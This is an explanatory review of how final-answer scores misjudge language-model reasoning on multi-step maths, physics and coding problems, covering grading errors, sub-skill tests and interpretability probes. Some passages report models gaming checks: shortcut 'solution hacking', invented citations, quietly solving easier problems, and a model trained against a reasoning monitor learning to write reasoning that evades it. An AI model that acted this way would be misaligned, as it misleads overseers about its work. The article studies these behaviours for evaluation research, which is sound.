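# Final-answer accuracy and sub-skill diagnostics for language models on multi-step problems

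## What a final-answer score measures and what it leaves out

Researchers test language models on multi-step problems, in which later results depend on earlier ones, such as school arithmetic word problems, physics calculations and long programming tasks. Most of these tests give one mark per problem. A program compares the model's last answer with a reference answer and ignores whatever the model wrote before it. The model's final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the two answers match, and people often read it as a measure of how well the model reasons.

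Solving a multi-step problem takes several abilities, but the final-answer mark covers all of them at once. A sub-skill is one of these abilities, such as setting up the equation or doing the arithmetic. A sub-skill diagnostic is a test or analysis that scores each one separately. Diagnostics take more work than a single mark, so they are worthwhile only if they explain failures or predict success on whole problems.

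### One problem, one mark

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *SMART*, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Caroline is three times older than Ben, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Chris is 4. How old is Caroline? A model usually writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Here it needs two steps: Ben is 4 × 2 = 8, and Caroline is 8 × 3 = 24. The model gets the mark because its final answer matches the reference answer, 24.

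Suppose the model writes 8 × 3 = 36. Its setup and plan are correct, but it scores zero, the same as a model that wrote nonsense. This is a false negative, where the examiner marks sound reasoning wrong. Suppose instead that the model adds the two multipliers to get 5, multiplies by Chris's age to get 20, and then adds Chris's age again for no reason. It reaches 24 and gets full marks. This is a false positive, a correct final answer with unsound reasoning behind it. False negatives can also occur because the examiner accepts only one reading of the question. Taking "two times older" to mean three times as old is defensible English and makes Ben 12 and Caroline 48, but that answer also scores zero.

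There are still good reasons to mark only the final answer. A program can mark thousands of answers without anyone reading them. Two examiners with the same key and matching rule will agree, whereas two people grading an essay may not. Scores can be compared between models that reason in different styles, because a model may take any route to the answer. The final answer is also mostly what users want, as when someone asks for Caroline's age.

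The alternatives also have problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. Many of the answers are naturally formulas, which can be written in many equivalent forms. They considered having a language model judge whether two formulas agree, but decided against it because the judge would add its own errors. Instead, they changed these problems to ask for numbers. For example, one contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, convert to light in a solid. The organisers supplied a coupling strength, a frequency, a refractive index and two axion masses, and asked for two numerical rates, which are unlikely to be guessed and can be checked without judgement.

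### Two routes to a right answer

A little algebra shows how far the score can drift from the reasoning. Let s be the share of problems on which a model reasons soundly. Let m be the chance that sound reasoning still ends in a wrong mark, whether through a slip, a format error or a faulty key. Let f be the chance that unsound reasoning ends in a right one. A model can gain a mark by reasoning soundly and not losing it, or by reasoning unsoundly and being lucky, so its final-answer accuracy A is

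A = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

Consider three invented models, each facing 1,000 problems.

| Model | s | m | f | Sound, marked right | Sound, marked wrong | Unsound, marked right | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Second | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 | 600 | 0 | 100 | 70% |
| Third | 0.875 | 0.20 | 0 | 700 | 175 | 0 | 70% |

These models have the same leaderboard score, but the differences between them matter to anyone who wants to improve or rely on them. If the third model's losses are all arithmetic, a reliable calculator would raise its score to 87.5%. A calculator wouldn't help the second model, which never slips, but a change of question format would affect its score. Its f of 0.25 matches the success rate of blind guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options, so asking for a number instead would push its score down towards 60%.

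Rearranging the formula gives s = (A − f)/(1 − m − f), as long as m and f add up to less than 1. (Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.) If m and f are unknown, a score of 70% is compatible with any s from 0, with an f of 0.70, to 1, with an m of 0.30. Suppose someone reads a sample of solutions and establishes that m is at most 0.20 and f at most 0.25. Then s must lie between 0.60 and 0.875, and the second and third models sit at the two ends of that range. The range is still wide, but it was narrowed by reading solutions rather than by marking more answers.

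The formula treats each solution as either sound or unsound, but real solutions are often sound for five steps and questionable on the sixth. Because m and f are averages over a particular set of problems, nobody should apply a value from one test to another. Estimating f also requires reading solutions that reached the right answer, which is the work that answer matching is meant to avoid.

### From one mark to several skills

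A developer who knew s would know how often the reasoning fails, but not where. The usual starting point for breaking a solution into parts is George Pólya's 1945 teaching manual, *How to Solve It*, which gave students a four-stage checklist: understand the problem, make a plan, carry out the plan, and look back. In the Caroline problem, understanding means seeing that her age is the unknown, that Chris's age is given, and that two ratios connect them. The plan is to find Ben's age first. Carrying it out gives 8 for Ben and then 24 for Caroline. Looking back means confirming that 24 is three times 8 and that 8 is twice 4.

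In the last stage of Pólya's problem-solving method, the solver asks separately whether they can check the result and whether they can check the argument. An examiner who marks only final answers checks the result but not the argument.

Hou and colleagues build one test for each stage. The model has to extract the key information from a problem, write the problem in a formal language that a solver program can evaluate, calculate from mathematical notation alone, and find and repair errors planted in a worked solution. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, distinguish two broader skills, abstract formulation (turning the words into the right mathematical expression without evaluating it) and arithmetic computation. They object that final-answer accuracy merges the two, so a wrong answer could equally be a failure of reasoning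 or of multiplication.

Pólya wrote his stages as advice for teachers and students and did not treat them as rigid divisions. He expected solvers to change their view of a problem repeatedly as they worked, and he told them to check each step while carrying out the plan, well before the stage called looking back. A benchmark with a separate test for each stage therefore depends on an assumption Pólya never made, namely that a skill tested alone is the same skill the model uses in the middle of a whole problem. Whether a model that succeeds on every part also succeeds on the whole problem is a separate empirical question.

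Breaking scores down by type of task shows which tasks a model fails at, but not which sub-skills it lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks. As EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October the agents succeeded without human intervention on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, and on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures are useful to a manager deciding which tasks to give the agents. But each is still a score for whole tasks, and the s, m and f behind it remain hidden. We can't tell from the 25% rate whether the agents misunderstood the serving code, planned badly, or wrote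 nearly correct programs and failed to test them.

A breakdown by task type helps prevent readers from mistaking a change in the mix of tasks for a change in the agents' ability. If an equal number of tasks came from each of these two types, the overall success rate would be 52%. If three quarters were monitoring tasks, it would be 65.5%, with no change in the agents. OpenAI also reported that unaided success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but warned that the researchers may have changed what they assigned in the meantime.

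### Scores near the ceiling

Final-answer scores on many well-posed problems are now very high. A typical problem in *TheoPhysEval* would take a world expert about a day or less, and a specialist from a neighbouring field much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and code execution, answered 49 of the 50 correctly at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, got 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once per condition, so gaps of a few problems may be noise.

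Opus 5.5 lost four marks for four different reasons, which a final-answer score counts equally. On one problem, it misread the question and took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data specified. On another, it made a mathematical error about how fast an infinite series converges. On the third, it had a technical failure, repeatedly hitting its output limit and returning nothing valid, though it solved the same problem in a separate run without web search. No agent solved the fourth, an arguably awkward question that asked for the differential equation behind a given curve, where the solution involves some play on the question's terms.

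GLM 5.3 scored 21 with web search and 26 without. Chandra and colleagues trace the gap largely to one group of linked problems, where the agent with web access made an early sign error and carried it through the rest, losing several marks from a single mistake. The lower score may not mean that reading the literature harmed it.

When nearly every answer is right, mistakes in the answer key matter a great deal. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had contributed those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected key in every case, so most of the failures first recorded for Astra were due to the experts' errors.

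Errors in the answer key matter most for strong models because they account for a larger share of those models' recorded failures. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of problems, and that correct answers to those problems are always marked wrong. A model that truly fails 30% of the problems will have a recorded failure rate of 32.1%, with about one in fifteen of those failures due to the key. A model that truly fails 2% will have a recorded failure rate of 4.9%, with about 60% of those failures due to the key, so most of its recorded errors would not reveal weaknesses in the model.

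For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six well-known physics benchmarks. On four of them, they reviewed only questions where OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt, 250 in all. They attributed 143 of these failures to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to a grading program that rejected a correct answer, and 12 to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

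Repairing the tests raised the scores a lot. The cleanest comparison is CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, because the auditors kept 49 of them and graded them the same way before and after. They repaired 29, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad expert-written benchmark, it rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the auditors dropped 86 of the 202 questions, so the scores before and after come from rather different tests.

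Some genuine failures remained after the repairs. On one question about vacuum diagrams, GPT-5.6-Sol found the three symmetry factors (48, 16 and 128) correctly in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192, and each time the model reported the sum of their reciprocals. The model seems to have misunderstood the question rather than the physics, but a final-answer score gives zero for either kind of error.

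Even a perfect score doesn't measure the work done before someone poses the question. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a problem and made it concrete. In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, current agents are poor at dropping a problem that is too hard and finding a simpler, equally interesting one. Pólya included that move in his planning questions, asking whether you could imagine a more accessible related problem.

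Audits of this sort mostly start from answers that an examiner marked wrong. They reduce m but leave f unchanged, because nobody rechecks the solutions whose answers matched. Lucky guesses are not much of a concern for *TheoPhysEval*, because an agent will rarely hit a long decimal by accident. But an agent can get the right decimal from a numerical script and still write a derivation with a gap in it. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems in theoretical physics, asks models to derive results as well as compute them, on the grounds that numerical agreement does not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

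## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

To estimate f, the chance that unsound reasoning earns a mark, someone has to read the solutions that reached the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues did this for physics in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write step-by-step solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error.

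All 83 solutions with wrong answers also contained errors, so we can fill in the formula from the previous section. The share of sound solutions, s, is 130 out of 237, or 55%. Of the 107 unsound solutions, 24 reached the right answer, so f is 22%. No sound solution ended in a wrong answer, so m is zero, partly because the team had dropped ambiguous questions and corrected the answer key for 14 of the 79 questions. The models' final-answer accuracy of 65% is therefore ten points higher than their share of sound solutions.

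The 24 false positives make up 22% of the unsound solutions but 16% of the correct answers. Researchers usually report the second figure, because readers can use it to judge how far to trust a correct answer. Below, "false-positive rate" means the percentage of correct answers that were reached by unsound reasoning.

### How graders find unsound steps

The most trusted method of checking reasoning is to have a subject expert read every step. Yeadon and colleagues asked graders to identify the first step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier work. Abandoning a failed approach carries no penalty, but a false statement made along the way still counts. Omitting a proof counts only if the next step is wrong. Under this lenient rule, a solution that jumps to the right number without stating anything false would pass. Other researchers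 fail such solutions, so false-positive rates from different studies are hard to compare.

In a pilot, six graders read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of graders agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it first appeared in. In the main study, physicists graded about three quarters of the solutions and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Sixteen of the 24 false positives got their label this way, so the 16% rate depends heavily on one person's judgement.

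Agreement was slightly higher on contest proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with olympiad experience mark more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Judges who tend to make the same mistakes would agree more often than this assumes, so the true error rate could be higher.

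Having experts read solutions is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. They may give the model general instructions or a rubric listing what a sound solution to the particular problem must establish, and they may also train it on solutions that people have already graded. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time on 292 contest proofs. Training a small open model on human-graded proofs raised its score from 70.7% to 83.8%.

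Model graders do worse on some other material, such as solutions written by students. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model graders with experts on these solutions and found that even the two best graders differed from the experts' scores by at least two points on 26.3% and 28.7% of them.

An agreement rate can also hide an imbalance between missed errors and false alarms. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders on 859 solutions that had reached the right answer. Gemini and the human graders agreed on 88% of them. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people judged unsound, but also 93 of the 555 that people judged sound. That false-alarm rate is tolerable when about a third of the solutions are unsound, as they were here. If only 5% were unsound, a grader with the same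 error rates would flag about 21% of all solutions, and roughly three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

### Six kinds of false positive

Mang and colleagues began with a small, 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for every correct final answer. They used Gemini to review a sample of its solutions to competition and olympiad problems and propose a list of ways the solutions went wrong. Four graders with advanced mathematical training then read the solutions and revised the list into six types of error.

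| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancels" the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is right | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the pattern true for all n, which it is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after a confused passage that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
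| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

A single solution can contain several types of unsound reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a given equation. It tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, which is a miracle step. It checked this pair only for n = 1 but later presented it as the solution for every n, which is an inductive overgeneralization. While arguing that no other pair works, it also read f²(n) as n squared, although the problem's notation means applying f twice. That mistake didn't affect the answer.

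In a second, more obvious miracle step, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73.

To find out where the correct value came from, Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce it without written working. They made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely attempts. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other types of false positive. Random guessing can't explain these rates. Some of the problems came from the AIME, a US contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model is also unlikely to have worked out the answers to the hardest problems internally, since it got fewer than 20% of them right even with written steps.

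Mang and colleagues think memorised answers from the training data are a likely contributor, though they stress that the evidence is only a correlation. The way solutions are selected also explains part of the gap between 83% and 63%. A jump counts as a miracle step only if it lands on the right value, and solutions that jump to a wrong value are left out of the comparison because their final answers are wrong. The miracle-step group will therefore contain many problems whose answers the model can produce directly, from memory or by an educated guess.

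To see whether stronger models have the same fault, Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only by unsound reasoning. Each stronger model wrote one solution per question, and people graded them. GPT-5-thinking got 29 answers right, but 4 of those were false positives, meaning that the reasoning was unsound. False positives made up 8 of 27 correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, and 12 of 25 for o4-mini.

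The questions were of a kind that makes false positives likely, so these are not general false-positive rates. For example, one geometry question puts four points on a line without giving their order, and every model overlooked the other possible orders. With fewer than 30 answers per model, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be due to chance. The graders also noted that o4-mini wrote very briefly, which sometimes made it hard to tell whether its reasoning was valid.

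### How often correct answers hide unsound work

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach correct answers by "solution hacking", where a model uses search, enumeration or guesswork for the step that the question-setter wanted it to derive. Eleven models answered contest and frontier questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three language models judged the solutions. The share of correct answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model. It was about 21% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

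The panel agreed with experts on 75.4% of a separate sample. It missed 39% of the solutions that experts called hacked and flagged 17% of those they called clean. With those error rates, the panel would flag 17% of the solutions of a model that never took a shortcut, and would overstate any true hacking rate below about 30%. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are lower bounds therefore holds only where hacking is common. The false-alarm rate does vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems.

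Gemini's figure may also be low because both of its judges had to agree to flag a solution. No model judged its own work, so Gemini had only two judges, while most other models had three, and any two of them could flag a solution.

A hacked solution can also be sound. One question gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer. The solution is still weak evidence of the skill the question was written to test. The 8.2% to 44.1% range therefore includes sound but unintended solutions as well as unsound ones.

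Ren and colleagues also told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline questions. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy on hard questions fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were correct and that the panel did not flag as hacked fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from answers the panel considered hacked.

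#### Repeated attempts

False positives matter more when a model gets many attempts. A common measure, pass@N, counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem soundly but has a 1% chance per attempt of reaching the right answer by unsound reasoning. Its chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested open models on competition problems with up to 256 attempts each. People checked the solutions for skipped reasoning, faulty logic, miscalculation and misunderstood concepts. Extra attempts raised both the automatic and human-checked scores but did not close the gap between them. The gap was especially wide for pass@N and smaller when a second model chose one of the N solutions,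 which is closer to how someone would use the system.

In one example, Llama 3.1 70B's solution to an AIME problem has seven headed steps that are supposed to count the cases, derive a formula and simplify it. The solution does none of these things but still gives the correct answer, 245.

Mang and colleagues gave their small model 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem. It produced at least one solution that Gemini accepted as sound on 26.7% of the problems. The figure was 31.2 percentage points higher when only the final answer had to be correct.

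#### When graders require a proof

In a stricter comparison, Dekoninck and colleagues asked models for full proofs on 112 recent competition problems that also have final answers, and graded the proofs that came with correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its score, but o3 lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

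Gradings from earlier in 2025 found far larger gaps. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems with a definite answer, the models got between 30.8% and 63.2% right. Three of the five gave no fully correct solution to any problem they answered correctly, and the best model did so for 14.3% of its correct answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 US olympiad, which asks for proofs. The best model scored 12.6 out of 42, and seven scored below 5%.

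Most of the models that Petrov and colleagues tried as graders gave scores that were far too high. One gave 23.8 points to a set of proofs that human graders had given 1.2.

These results are now out of date. A few months later, Dekoninck and colleagues found that o4-mini solved almost 20% of the olympiad shortlist problems they gave it, whereas the best model in the earlier shortlist study had solved 3.8%.

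With research-level questions, the faults look different. First Proof is a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished work, and its authors wrote reports on how systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro had failed. From these reports, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, drew four types of failure:

- inventing a citation
- asserting an important claim without proof, as if it were common knowledge
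- quietly solving an easier problem
- getting each local step right without showing that the steps fit together

They then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model. They confirmed no invented citations, but all eight proofs relied on at least one unsupported claim. On a question about the relation between two probability distributions, the model stated the claim that makes the question hard as a "fundamental result", although it is false. An automatic citation check would have found nothing wrong. None of the eight proofs reached a correct result, so they help describe how research proofs fail but cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

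#### Evidence from outside mathematics and physics

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* uses ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. One model attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and another judged whether its written reasoning showed an understanding of the rule. In 38% of the 480 attempts, either the answer was correct but the reasoning was judged flawed, or the answer was wrong but the reasoning was judged sound. Because the figure combines both cases, it isn't a false-positive rate, and it depends on a single model's judgement.

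A parallel in software is code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use. Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the finished program, which check what the code does and little else. For its *Research Update*, the evaluation organisation METR tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of the agent's submissions (±19 percentage points) passed the tests written by the projects' own developers. METR reviewed 15 submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge.

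But only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, and only one of the four was a false positive in the strict sense, because it got the main function wrong. The others did the main job but lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that fixing each of the four would take a person 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours to do a typical task from scratch. The test results were mostly correct about the main function, but the tests did not cover the rest of the work. METR also excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human developer's solution online, much as a model might recall an answer to a well-known problem.

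### Objections to counting false positives

#### Some flaws are harmless

A problem in Mang and colleagues' paper partly supports the reply that many of these flaws don't matter. A point goes through the same three-part move six times and ends at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The original model counted each part as a whole move, so it undid two moves instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), but only because two moves return every point to where it started. A version trained with rubric-based rewards identified this pattern and used it to get the answer, then made a slip while double-checking. Under Gemini's instructions, both solutions counted as flawed.

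If the point had moved five times instead of six, the first method would have given a wrong answer and the second a right one. We can therefore learn something from the first flaw about how the model would do on similar problems, but very little from the second. Wang and colleagues told their graders to ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. Mang and colleagues counted such errors as "outcome irrelevance", the rarest of their six types, so leaving it out would not eliminate the problem.

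#### Graders make mistakes

Graders might be finding faults that aren't there, as Gemini did with 93 sound solutions. They can also miss real faults, especially when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and introduced flaws without changing the answer, by shuffling the steps, deleting one, removing a fact from the question, or replacing the argument with a circular one. OpenAI's o1 detected 25.2% of the flaws, and the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%. People detected 74.5% on an easier set of problems.

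In one problem, Jeff had 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution's only justification for its figure of 20 trucks was an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had not written.

These tests are somewhat artificial. Many people would forgive a missing step in a simple problem, and the human graders were close to chance on that type of flaw. Still, the results suggest that model graders sometimes fill in missing steps themselves when the final answer is correct. Rates of unsound reasoning based on such graders could be too low, while an overly strict grader would make them too high. We can't tell which error is larger without a sample of solutions graded by people.

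#### The written reasoning may not be the real reasoning

A deeper objection is that a chain of thought may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Mang and colleagues' probe supports this, since their model could often answer correctly without writing any steps. Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence when they asked open models to grade solutions. They altered the models' internal activations so that the correct final answer registered as wrong, but left the solution's steps unchanged, and many of the verdicts flipped. In their written reasoning, the models often presented a verdict as the result of checking the solution, but the final answer also influenced it.

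Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a model trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning learns to write reasoning that gets past the monitor. They also cite MonitorBench, a 2026 study in which a planted hint about the answer was harder to detect when it mainly affected the final response rather than the steps before it.

A model might work out an answer properly but explain it badly, in which case the grader records a false positive even though the hidden computation was sound. It might also recall an answer and then write a flawless derivation, and a careful reader could not detect the recall. Step grading therefore measures the quality of the written argument, which is what a mathematician or engineer needs if they are going to rely on that argument. Step grades are weaker evidence about whether the model would solve a new problem.

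### Proofs that a machine can check

When a problem has a precise formal statement, a program can grade the solution. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a line only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. This rules out most of the false positives that Mang and colleagues describe. To cancel a factor of x from both sides of an equation, a model has to prove that x isn't zero. Lean also does not accept checks of n = 1, 2 and 3 as a proof for every n.

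A miracle step does no harm when the model must prove its answer in Lean. The model may get the value 73 from memory or a lucky guess, but it still has to prove that 73 is correct. The proof can be checked without knowing where the number came from or whether the chain of thought accurately recorded the model's computation. For the statement as formalized, f is therefore zero. However, m can rise, because Lean rejects proofs for small slips that a human grader would forgive.

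The formal statement may still not match the original question, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a careless choice of number type can change the problem. A model could also prove an easier statement than the one intended, as some did in prose on First Proof. A person still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

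Wang and colleagues point out that translating ordinary mathematics into formal language was a serious obstacle in 2025. Models were also much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best formal model they compared solved under 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the problems they graded from that set. Models have since become far better at formal proof, but many tasks still have no agreed formal statement. In physics, a solution may depend on whether an approximation is reasonable, and METR's reviewers had to decide whether code was readable enough for others to maintain.

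## Separating the set-up of a problem from its calculation

Wrong answers need checking as well as right ones, because models sometimes set up a problem correctly and then miscalculate. To find out how often this happens, Cheng and colleagues tested the set-up, which they call abstract formulation, separately from the arithmetic.

### One problem in four versions

In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. The models saw it in four versions.

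| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | How much does Weng earn at $12 an hour for 50 minutes? | 10 |
| Arithmetic only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Expression with numbers | The original question, but asking for an expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Expression with symbols | How much does she earn at $x an hour for y minutes? | x × (y/60) |

The second version removes the story, and the last two remove the calculation. A model that writes x × (y/60) has correctly set up pay as rate times time and converted the minutes to hours. If it then gets the original question wrong, the error is probably in its arithmetic.

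The problems came from two standard sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. SVAMP contains one-step word problems, some with irrelevant numbers. The models were versions of Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They are small and old by current standards.

A correct expression can take many forms, so GPT-4o-mini judged the symbolic answers. It agreed with people on 94% of 120 samples. A worked example in its instructions wrongly treats xz(1 − y)/100 and xz − (y/100)xz as equal. If y is 20, the first is −0.19xz and the second is 0.8xz. This error could have affected some percentage problems, but the main differences in the results are much larger than the judge's error rate.

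### What chain of thought improves

The models first had to answer without writing any steps. On GSM8K, they made fewer errors in writing the expression for a problem, with either numbers or symbols, than in evaluating it. Many of their wrong answers could therefore have come from mistakes in calculation rather than from misunderstanding the problem.

On SVAMP, by contrast, even the smallest models did well on the one-step calculations, often better than on formulation. Calculating 5 − 3 is easier than working out from a story that you need to subtract. But the models couldn't reliably carry out several operations in a row with nowhere to write the intermediate results.

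Chain of thought gives them somewhere to write. This table shows how many percentage points it added on GSM8K.

| Version | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Expression with symbols | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

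Cheng and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly helps with calculation. It improved formulation only slightly, even though the models had room to improve. Without chain of thought, Llama-3 8B got 45.7% of the symbolic expressions right, and Qwen2.5 32B got 76.8%.

But the comparison slightly disadvantages calculation, because a model runs its whole network once for each token, or small piece of text, that it writes. An expression with four operations takes many tokens, so the model gets many rounds of computation to produce it, while a bare number takes only one or a few. The formulation tests therefore already include some of the benefit of writing things down, which would leave less for chain of thought to add.

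The symbolic test also seems to require more than solving the original problem does. With chain of thought, Llama-3 8B wrote 56.7% of the symbolic expressions correctly. Its final-answer accuracy on the original problems rose by 64.8 points, so it was at least 64.8%. The model solved more problems than it could express in symbols, so solving a problem must not require that exact skill. It may have worked through the steps one at a time without forming the whole expression, or it may have found letters harder to handle than numbers. It may also have seen some GSM8K answers in training. Whatever the reason, 45.7% is probably too low an estimate of how often the model understood the set-up.

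Replacing x, y and z with random letters had a smaller effect, lowering Llama-3 8B's score from 45.7% to 41.0% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 61.5% to 58.0%.

### The operation appears before the result

Separate tests show that a model can formulate and can calculate, but not that it does one and then the other when it answers the original question. Cheng and colleagues looked for this sequence inside the models with a technique called activation patching. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, at every position in the text. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another:

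1. Run the model on a problem in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and save the activations. The answer is 8.
2. Run it on a nearly identical problem in which the person eats 3 apples. The answer is 2.
3. Run the second problem again, but at one layer replace the activations at the last position with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from 2 towards 8, where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch.

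The two problems differ only in whether they require addition or subtraction. If replacing one problem's activations at some layer with the other's changes the answer, that layer must carry information about which operation to use. Repeating the procedure with problems that differ only in their numbers shows the layer at which information about the numbers arrives.

In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, the operation appears at the last position around layers 13 and 14. The numbers follow at layers 15 and 16, and the model starts to compute the result around layer 18. Both Qwen models that the team examined showed the same order at deeper layers.

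Transplants between less similar problems support this reading. Suppose the saved activations come from 5 + 3 and the receiving problem is 11 − 7. Activations copied at layers 13 and 14 push the model towards the answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so they transfer the operation but not the numbers. Activations copied at layer 18 push it towards 8, the answer to 5 + 3.

In the most convincing transplant, the team saved activations from a story with no numbers, whose answer is "x − y", and copied them into a story that calls for 5 + 3. The model's preference began to shift from 8 to 2 at layer 13 and had flipped by layer 15. The symbolic story couldn't have supplied the answer 2, so the model must have combined the transplanted subtraction with the 5 and 3 already in the problem. This worked even when the two stories had nothing in common.

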